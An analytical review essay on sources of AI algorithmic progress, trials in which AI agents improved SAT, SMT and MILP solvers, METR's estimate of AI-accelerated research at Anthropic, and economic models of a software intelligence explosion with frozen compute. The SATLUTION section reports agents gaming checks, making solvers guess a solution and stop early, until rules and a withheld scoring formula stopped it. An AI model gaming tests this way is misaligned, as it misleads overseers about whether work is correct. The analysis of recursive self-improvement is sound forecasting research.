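The speedrun keeps the training text constant, and Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments used a single collection of text, so neither measures the gains from better data. Better data may have been the larger source of progress.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. The researchers trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

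Multiplying these factors would give a 44-fold gain, but replacing both the data and the design produced a gain of only 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Improvements to data and design therefore overlap when measured in compute. The researchers found that the two effects mostly added up in test scores, but a one-point increase can correspond to different amounts of compute at different score levels.

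The result depends on the models being small. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection helps it more, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a study in which not filtering at all worked best with enough compute. Most of the newer collections also draw on the same web pages, and researchers cannot improve the selection forever. The experiment did not test text written by AI systems or human experts, which could extend the supply.

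Gundlach puts more weight on how developers use data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and the balance between the model's size and the amount of data was probably poor. Gundlach suspects that better text of the same quantity would have cut the compute needed by only a factor of two to four. The rest of the apparent gain of about tenfold would come from using more text and repeating it less.

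A cost comparison gives a broader check. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's finding that training a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests one way to divide this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

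The division is a rough guess, and Byrnes is an outsider to language-model training. The division implies a software gain of 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach puts the fall in hardware prices at 11-fold, which would leave about 55-fold for software. Byrnes expects code efficiency to reach a ceiling, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year.

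None of these measurements includes the gains from training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers use this method to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. But these models also use much more compute for each answer.

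The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. The method reinforces correct answers, so it can't improve a model that never finds one. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some rewards, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from Transformers grows with compute, but nobody has done this for reinforcement learning.

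Companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining, so estimates for the most advanced models remain rough. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. It also compares two models trained with roughly the same compute. The open model gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. This comparison may omit compute used for larger models whose outputs helped to train gpt-oss-20b.

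Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods cannot explain much progress at a nearly constant scale, so better data and reinforcement learning probably account for most of it. This observation is the most direct evidence that the largest models can keep improving when training runs stop growing. But it covers only one year, and the companies' total compute for experiments and running models could still have grown.

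### If training compute stops growing

Freezing compute would immediately end one kind of measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Transformers of an unchanging design appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over LSTMs purely because the models get larger and use more compute.

The measurements at a fixed small scale suggest a much lower starting rate than Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

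| Measurement | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer or Chinchilla correction | about 1.3-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | model design and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | the speedrun's gains, spread over 2019–2026 | about 1.6-fold |

The rates are similar partly by coincidence, since they cover different things. If efficiency kept rising 1.6-fold a year, it would be about 110 times higher after a decade, compared with ten billion times higher at tenfold a year. The low rates come from research by people, so automated researchers might exceed them. The low rates also leave out reinforcement learning, which may now be the more important source of progress.

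The same evidence supports a more optimistic reading. If researchers had reached 2 × 10²³ operations while still using LSTMs, switching to Transformers would have given them a roughly 10,000-fold gain on the same hardware. Forethought argues that each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile, and that some methods suited to today's much larger models may still be undiscovered. A freeze would not delay the benefit of such a method, because the computers it needs already exist.

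Such discoveries may also be easier to recognize at large scale. Even a poorly implemented Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM if both models were large enough. At small scale, a good idea can lose to an older method that researchers have tuned for years.

The optimistic reading is right only if more methods like the Transformer exist and researchers can find them with the compute they have. There is little evidence about how many remain. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two large scale-dependent changes in the period they studied, and Epoch AI doubts in its review that more are easy to find, since people have already looked.

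Small experiments would be enough in one of the two known cases but not in the other. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper improvement in three days on eight older GPUs, so automated researchers could search for similar differences with little compute. But the Chinchilla correction saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations, a thousand times the scale of the largest LSTM runs, so small experiments would have missed it. Kaplan and colleagues made the original mistake partly because they had studied models that were too small.

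Large experiments would remain possible after a freeze, but each would take chips away from other research. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at a small scale but fail at a large one. Work on data may depend less on large experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that automated researchers could train models on different selections of text and compare the results. They would still have to show that a selection that helps a small model also helps a large one.

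## Trials in which AI systems did the research

People did nearly all of the research behind the older records, and skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. Since 2025, several groups have given the same kind of work to AI agents, programs that use language models to write code, test it and choose what to try next based on the results. The new software still has to beat human-written software on the same machine, so these trials come closer than any other evidence to showing what happens when research labour is cheap and hardware stays the same. Some groups also report what they spent on agents and on tests, making it possible to compare the costs of labour and experiments.

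In these trials, though, only the test machine stays the same. The agents run on modern data-centre chips, and one of the searches used hundreds of processors to test candidates.

### Rewriting a whole SAT solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial. The team, mostly at Nvidia, gave its system, SATLUTION, five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, including the winner, Kissat. One Claude model studied the code and the latest results and planned a change, and a second Claude model wrote it.

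Each new version had to pass two checks before it was scored. First, it had to compile and handle 115 small formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer. Then it ran on larger problems with known answers, while a separate program checked every solution and every proof that no solution existed. Versions that passed both checks ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition. With 800 CPU nodes, the team could test two solvers on the full set in 5,000 seconds, the time limit for a single problem.

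The agents went through 70 of these cycles. Eleven versions crashed on some problems, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine performed much worse than before. The average score improved quickly in the first 5 to 10 cycles, as the agents combined the strengths of the five solvers, and more slowly after that. The agents took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 problems.

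The agents had tuned their solver on those problems, so the 2025 problems, which were new to it, are a fairer test. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat, solved 331. Both of these totals are slightly higher than the official ones because the hardware was different. If the team picked its three best versions by their 2025 results, luck explains a little of the lead.

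The runner-up, Kissat, was essentially the 2024 winner entered again, so it represents the state of the field when SATLUTION started. The best evolved version solved 16 more problems than Kissat, while the 2025 winner solved 3 more in these runs and 6 more in the official ones. A few weeks of automated work therefore achieved roughly three to five times as much as that year's competition. But 2025 was a weak year, and people have made larger gains in a good one. In 2020, the first version of Kissat solved 31 more problems than the previous winner.

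*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists the 2025 winner among the solvers that developers improved with language models. Kissat is therefore the better baseline for what people had done without language models.

A gain of 16 problems may be equivalent to a little more than tripling computing power. The best parallel solver of 2026 used 6.4 times as much core time as the single-core winner to solve 24 more problems, and the estimate assumes that each extra problem multiplies the core time by the same factor. The estimate is crude because the problems were different.

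The agents needed a good deal of human help. Yu and colleagues wrote the program that checked the answers, the testing system and an initial set of rules, which covered the basics of SAT solving and prohibited various shortcuts. In an earlier attempt without the rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula had a solution and stop early. Even with the rules, the team withheld the competition's scoring formula until after cycle 33 so that the agents would not learn tricks for it. People also fixed wrong answers and memory errors, and in the later stages they chose the general direction of the work. The agents were good at programming but lacked ideas specific to SAT.

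Most of the improvements adapt known techniques. For example, the evolved solver adjusts during a run how much effort it spends simplifying clauses, breaks symmetries, and stores watched literals more compactly. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the changes are too entangled for the team to tell how much each contributed.

The language models cost $1,938, and testing took about 90,000 processor-hours, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices. Testing therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the cost, excluding the team's own time. This shows how much labour's share of the cost falls when agents do the programming. With half as many processors, testing for the same 70 cycles would have taken twice as long, however many agents were available. More labour could have helped only by producing better changes or finding cheaper ways to test them.

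### A separate solver for every kind of problem

Cheap AI labour also makes it practical to write programs that would not be worth a programmer's time. Green and colleagues took 189 families of SAT formulas, each from a single source, and had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol write a solver from scratch for each family. Each agent had two hours of working time and up to ten rounds of testing. It could study 80 percent of the formulas in its family, and the rest were held back for the final test.

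The new solver for each family was compared with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the formulas the agent could study. Each solver's score was its average running time, with an unsolved formula counted as twice the 600-second limit. The new solver had the lower score in 121 of the 189 families. Across all families, the new solvers' scores were 12 times lower on average, or 5 times lower when the time needed to check the answers is included. A new solver took an hour and a half and $37 to produce.

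The agents recognized what a formula was about and chose a suitable method from the published literature, rather than inventing new algorithms. One family of formulas encodes the question of whether a certain number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver treats such a formula as a long list of clauses and has to search. The specialized solver counts the rooks and the rows, and if there are more rooks than rows, it can prove at once that no arrangement exists.

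Some specialists were fragile. One was 10,000 times worse than the general solvers because its test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, which its agent had never seen. Another was 917 times better, but 3.6 times worse once the researchers included the time for checking its proofs. The advantage also shrank in practical use. The team put specialists into five real systems, such as tools for verifying circuits and installing software packages, and only two beat the existing software on new tasks. Some of the existing tools do not use SAT, and others save time by solving a series of related formulas together, which the specialists could not do.

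Writing a specialist program is worthwhile only if there are enough similar problems to solve. In simulations, it became the best choice for most families of formulas once there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. Many commercial users have workloads of that size, so they may be able to get a large one-time gain on existing hardware. That gain is hard to compare with the historical records, which measure how much one general program improved.

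Specialist solvers can also be combined into a general one. Green and colleagues report that a solver built this way, from over a hundred early versions, won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking for formulas that have a solution, because they list the combination of satsuma and Kissat as the overall winner.

The agents accounted for 91 percent of the cost of this trial and testing for the rest, whereas testing made up most of SATLUTION's cost. Tests in this trial could run for only 600 seconds per problem, compared with 5,000 for SATLUTION, and the problem families were often small. The relative cost of labour and experiments therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to test an idea. In AI research, the most informative experiment can be a very large training run, so the split is likely to be closer to SATLUTION's, or tilted even further towards experiments.

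### Starting points and problem sizes

A large improvement over a weak program may not advance the field. *AutoSAT* used language models to rewrite the heuristics of EasySAT, a simple solver, without changing its basic structure. The rewritten solver beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets, but Kissat on only 4.

Reported gains are usually modest when agents start with a mature program. SATLUTION solved 5 percent more problems than Kissat. The automated system that set the NanoGPT speedrun record in June 2026 improved on the previous record by 3 percent. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents tuned the settings of cvc5, a leading solver for SMT, which extends SAT to formulas that also contain things like arithmetic. On problems the agents had not used for tuning, with a limit of 24 seconds per problem, the average gain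 in problems solved was 7.8 percent on the 2026 competition set and 6.8 percent on the 2025 set.

Agents can also write competitive solvers from scratch, and they improved at this quickly during 2026. In March, *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) described a competitive SMT solver with no human-written code, though the model apparently could not produce full proofs for formulas that have no solution. In September, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) described a solver for linear arithmetic that an agent wrote over about a month. It solved more problems than opensmt, the winner of that division in the 2026 competition. Its developers could not rule out that the model had copied code from existing solvers in its training data, so the trial is better evidence that agents can program cheaply than that they can do new research.

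It is also uncertain whether gains on small problems carry over to large ones. Testing on small problems saves computation, which would matter greatly if the compute stock were frozen. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MILP-Evo* with SCIP, a widely used MILP solver. For each of four families of problems, a Gemini model was given only easy problems and spent 400 rounds rewriting SCIP's rules for splitting a problem into cases and for choosing cutting planes. The table shows how many times faster the rewritten solver was than SCIP with default settings, so a figure below 1 means it was slower.

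| Family of problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 5.8 | 6.4 | at least 3.9 |
| Auctions | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Set cover | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 1.0 |
| Facility location | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The new rules had their best result on the hard independent-set problems, which ask for the largest group of points in a network with no two linked. They solved all 50 within an hour each, while default SCIP solved 18 and the commercial solver COPT solved 43. In two of the other families, however, the rules that had won on easy problems lost on hard ones. The agents had found rules that worked on the problems easy enough for them to test, and AI researchers face the same risk when they try out ideas in small models.

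Other searches found gains that grew with the size of the problem. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) used agents to design solvers for random 3-SAT formulas with a hidden solution. These solvers simulate a physical system that comes to rest when it reaches a solution. The search produced 414 designs, and the researchers then tested one of the leading designs on new formulas against a carefully tuned version of the original solver.

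| Variables | Steps, tuned original (median) | Steps, new design (median) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 | 19-fold |
| 1,810 | 3.1 million | 125,000 | 25-fold |
| 2,560 | more than 25 million | 655,000 | more than 38-fold |

This looks like a scale-dependent improvement, though only over another solver of the same unusual type. The comparison counts simulation steps, so it doesn't show whether the new design is faster than an established SAT solver.

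The agents were guided in part by changing measures of success. To see whether changing the measures helped, Zhang and colleagues also ran the search twice with one fixed measure written by an expert. One run produced a solver that could handle 2,560 variables and was faster than the design in the table. The other run, with the same settings, reached only 640 variables. A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence of what agents can reliably achieve, especially if researchers tend to publish their successes. Repeating a search improves the odds of a good result, but it also multiplies the testing required.

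Changing the formula sometimes helps more than changing the solver. Akiba (2025), of Sakana AI, describes a programming contest in which a human team used a SAT solver to map mazes. The company's system, ShinkaEvolve, tried 320 variations of the team's code for about $60. The best variation first decided which rooms were connected, then which doors connected them. This reduced the solving time from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds for a maze of 18 rooms, and from 127 to 13 seconds for one of 24 rooms. The team later applied the same idea by hand to other problems.

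### Faster progress inside AI laboratories

Agents have also improved the software that AI companies use. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that inspired SATLUTION, repeatedly changes a program and keeps the versions that do best in automatic tests. Yu and colleagues note that it works on a single file of up to hundreds of lines. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a rule AlphaEvolve discovered for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another discovery made a matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which reduced the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 percent. These savings matter at Google's scale, but they are small compared with the speedrun's low estimate of a 1.6-fold yearly efficiency gain.

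METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a much larger effect. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those whose results a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI.

Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* how METR reached this estimate. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score and includes models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as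 fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One year therefore brought roughly as much progress as the previous two, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that including those models may lower the estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

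METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute was still growing, so the result cannot show how fast Anthropic would progress with its present chips alone.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to separate the two inputs to which it attributes capability growth, better software and more training compute. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If overall progress doubled while compute grew at its old rate, software must have improved more than twice as fast as before. For example, if compute and software each used to supply half of the growth, software now has to supply one and a half times the old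 total, or three times as much as before. If compute used to supply a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

The increase in research labour must be larger still, because new ideas also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to

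labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Without extra compute for experiments, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra estimates about tenfold, though very uncertainly. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, and with the value of 0.33 that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's spending, the same speedup would require 8 to 27 times as much labour.

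If these estimates are roughly right, a very large increase in labour has already produced a much smaller increase in progress. They also suggest that if training compute stopped growing but software kept its new pace, overall progress would at first fall from 2 to 1.5 times the old rate in the example where compute used to supply half of the growth. The fall would be greater if the faster software progress relied on growing compute for experiments.

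Progress may also have sped up for reasons that have little to do with AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress on a similar index also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast. A one-time improvement in training could also keep progress fast for a while, so the timing of the change does not show which explanation is right.

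Better evidence exists, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The assessment found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is also redacted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the finding depends on Anthropic's computing power continuing to grow.

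## Models of AI progress with compute frozen and research labour abundant

Nobody has tested what abundant research labour would achieve with a frozen compute stock, so economists and forecasters have built models of it. In some, the rate of software progress doubles for a while, and in others a decade of AI progress fits into a year. The difference depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well thinking can replace experiments, both of which are uncertain.

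### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. A company runs many copies of such a system on its existing chips to look for better software. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which then improve the software again. If each round goes faster than the last, progress accelerates without new hardware. This is commonly called a software intelligence explosion.

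The initial workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. This implies 20 million automated researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that all the computing power the company uses to run models would go to research, and that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones. But leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even one percent of the estimate would be a large increase.

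Software that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. A more efficient training method lets the company train a more capable system on those chips, and modellers have to guess how many ordinary researchers the better system is worth.

Progress then accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, and Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4.

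### Correcting for hardware that kept growing

These estimates come from decades in which researchers kept getting larger machines. Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to correct for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the estimate for computer vision, which they considered the best available, and adjusted it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
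|---|---|---|
| Starting value, from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Researchers find many of the easier ideas before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

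The factor of 9/16 corrects for scale-dependent improvements, because part of past progress came from easy ideas found at each new scale of hardware. To estimate that part, Davidson and Houlden compared two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. A method that includes such gains gives 9 months, while the fixed target score that Hernandez and Brown used gives 16 months. The correction is rough, because the two measurements also cover different years.

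The cut for experiment compute is smaller than the model's other assumptions imply. The simulation gives labour and experiment compute an exponent of 0.5 each. If both had grown equally fast in the past, freezing compute would halve the returns and give a final r of 0.8 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so researchers never got to do more experiments of that size, and freezing compute would hold them back less.

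Doubling r to account for capability is also a judgement. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2, with the same other adjustments, gives an r of 1.02. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors like these by varying r from 0.4 to 3.6, and it exceeds 1 in about 60 percent of their simulations.

### A simulation with constant compute

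The simulation begins when AI takes over all research and the supply of chips stops growing. Its results depend mainly on r, the initial speed-up in software progress, and how far software is from the best that is physically possible. The loss from many researchers working in parallel also affects how sharply the pace changes.

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, which raises labour 900-fold. If having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, software improves about 15 times as fast. A survey of five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because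 earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

The results are measured in years of progress at the recent overall pace, on the assumption that half of that progress came from software and half from more compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore equals six years of software progress at its recent rate.

| Progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
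|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures are close to what the guessed initial speed-ups would produce without feedback. To fit three years of progress into one at a steady pace, software would have to improve 6 times as fast, and 60 percent of the speed-ups in the assumed range are at least that large. Fitting ten years into one would require software to improve 20 times as fast, and 17 percent of the speed-ups are at least that large. Feedback matters more for short bursts. Ten years of progress fit into four months in 12 percent of the simulations, although no steady pace in the range is fast enough for that.

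With the median inputs, feedback speeds up progress only a little. Each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the one before, and r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. By the time software is a sixth of the way there, r has dropped below 1 and the pace of progress has risen by less than half. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say "garbage in, garbage out" of its inputs. They ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so the results are usually summarized as 60 and 20 percent.

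Small differences in the exponents can change the timing by years. Chan and colleagues combined Ho and Whitfill's doubtful average λ of 1.40 with the matching average β of 1.01 to get an r of about 1.4. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and no other obstacles, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden's median r is not much lower, but the same calculation with their exponents gives about ten years.

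### How far software could improve

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden start from a rough estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of 100-fold to a million-fold.

They then ask how much more efficient than human learning the best possible software could be.

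| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits behind the best human minds | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

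The factors multiply to between about 7,000 and 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden reduced the top of this range to ten billion because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule says that a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. Under the rule, a much smaller brain with far more experience could learn as much with less computation. The researcher James Tillman doubts this estimate in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode with Davidson. The estimate implies an ideal brain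 the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Without this factor, the others multiply to between about 700 and 900 million, which still leaves a great deal of room for improvement if they are right.

There is no historical example of gains this large. Davidson and Houlden note that the training efficiency for matching GPT-2 rose 100-fold in three years, and they know of no gain much larger than that over any period. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would raise efficiency more than tenfold. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, traces much of the disagreement between forecasters to a parameter that should fall as software approaches the limit of what its chips can do. Nobody can yet measure this parameter, and no historical case is a close enough parallel.

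### When experiments hold back the researchers

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Critics of the feedback argument doubt this. If researchers can judge some ideas only by trying them at scale, extra researchers will eventually spend their time waiting for chips.

Economists can represent both views with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

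pace of progress = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to their present levels, and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a), the form the simulation uses. When ρ is below 0, extra labour can make up for fixed compute only up to a point.

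Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 0.63, and its average with 1 is 0.815. Raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −5, gives a pace 2.8 times the original. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and the average approaches 0.5, so the pace can rise at most 32-fold.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
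|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Modest changes in ρ make little difference when labour grows tenfold but an enormous difference when it grows 900-fold, so data from a period of moderate growth are weak evidence about the ceiling.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how easily research labour can replace compute in AI research. Epoch AI argues that the two are probably complements, as inputs often are elsewhere in the economy. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth commonly use values equivalent to a ρ between −1 and −0.5, based on how labour and machinery replace each other in the wider economy. With equal weights on the two inputs, these values limit the speed-up in software progress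 to between two- and fourfold. But a researcher without a data centre may have more ways to keep working than a factory worker without a machine.

The equal weights are also an assumption. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. At ρ = −1, that slowdown implies a weight of only 0.07 on compute, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 13.5. At ρ = −0.2, the same slowdown raises the ceiling from 32 to more than 4,000. These guesses could easily be wrong, but they show that the ceiling depends on the weights as well as ρ.

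A high ceiling also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, doubling today's labour raises the pace by about half a doubling, but once labour has grown 900-fold, another doubling adds only a fifth of a doubling. Software could then keep speeding up its own improvement only if r, measured for labour and experiments growing together, were at least about 5. Davidson and Houlden's median exponents imply an r of 2.4, which is above the threshold of 2 at ρ = 0. At ρ = −0.2, automation would make software progress about ten times as fast, and the pace would then decline.

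### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute replaces labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 and fitted the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using about 26 percent more of it per employee, σ is about 2.6. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for fixed compute without limit. When σ is below 1, the feedback can produce explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

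They measured compute both as the number of operations available for research and as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The second measure assumes that a useful experiment has to grow along with those models.

| Data used | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
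| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions point to opposite conclusions because their prices moved in opposite directions. Each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of similar size became more expensive relative to wages. In that version σ is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. (A negative value is impossible in the model.)

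The data are too weak to show which version is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio that *The Information* reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

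The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which puts it below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and companies may have bought more compute for reasons other than its price.

### Doing more with the same experiments

The near-frontier version includes a number for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, the compute for one full-scale experiment is enough for a thousand useful smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu keep this number constant. If automated researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller runs, the same chips could run more useful experiments, and compute would be less of a bottleneck.

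Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and abundant labour might find better ways to do this. But small experiments would have missed the Chinchilla correction. Tillman and Davidson discuss the same difficulty for automated researchers in Forethought's podcast.

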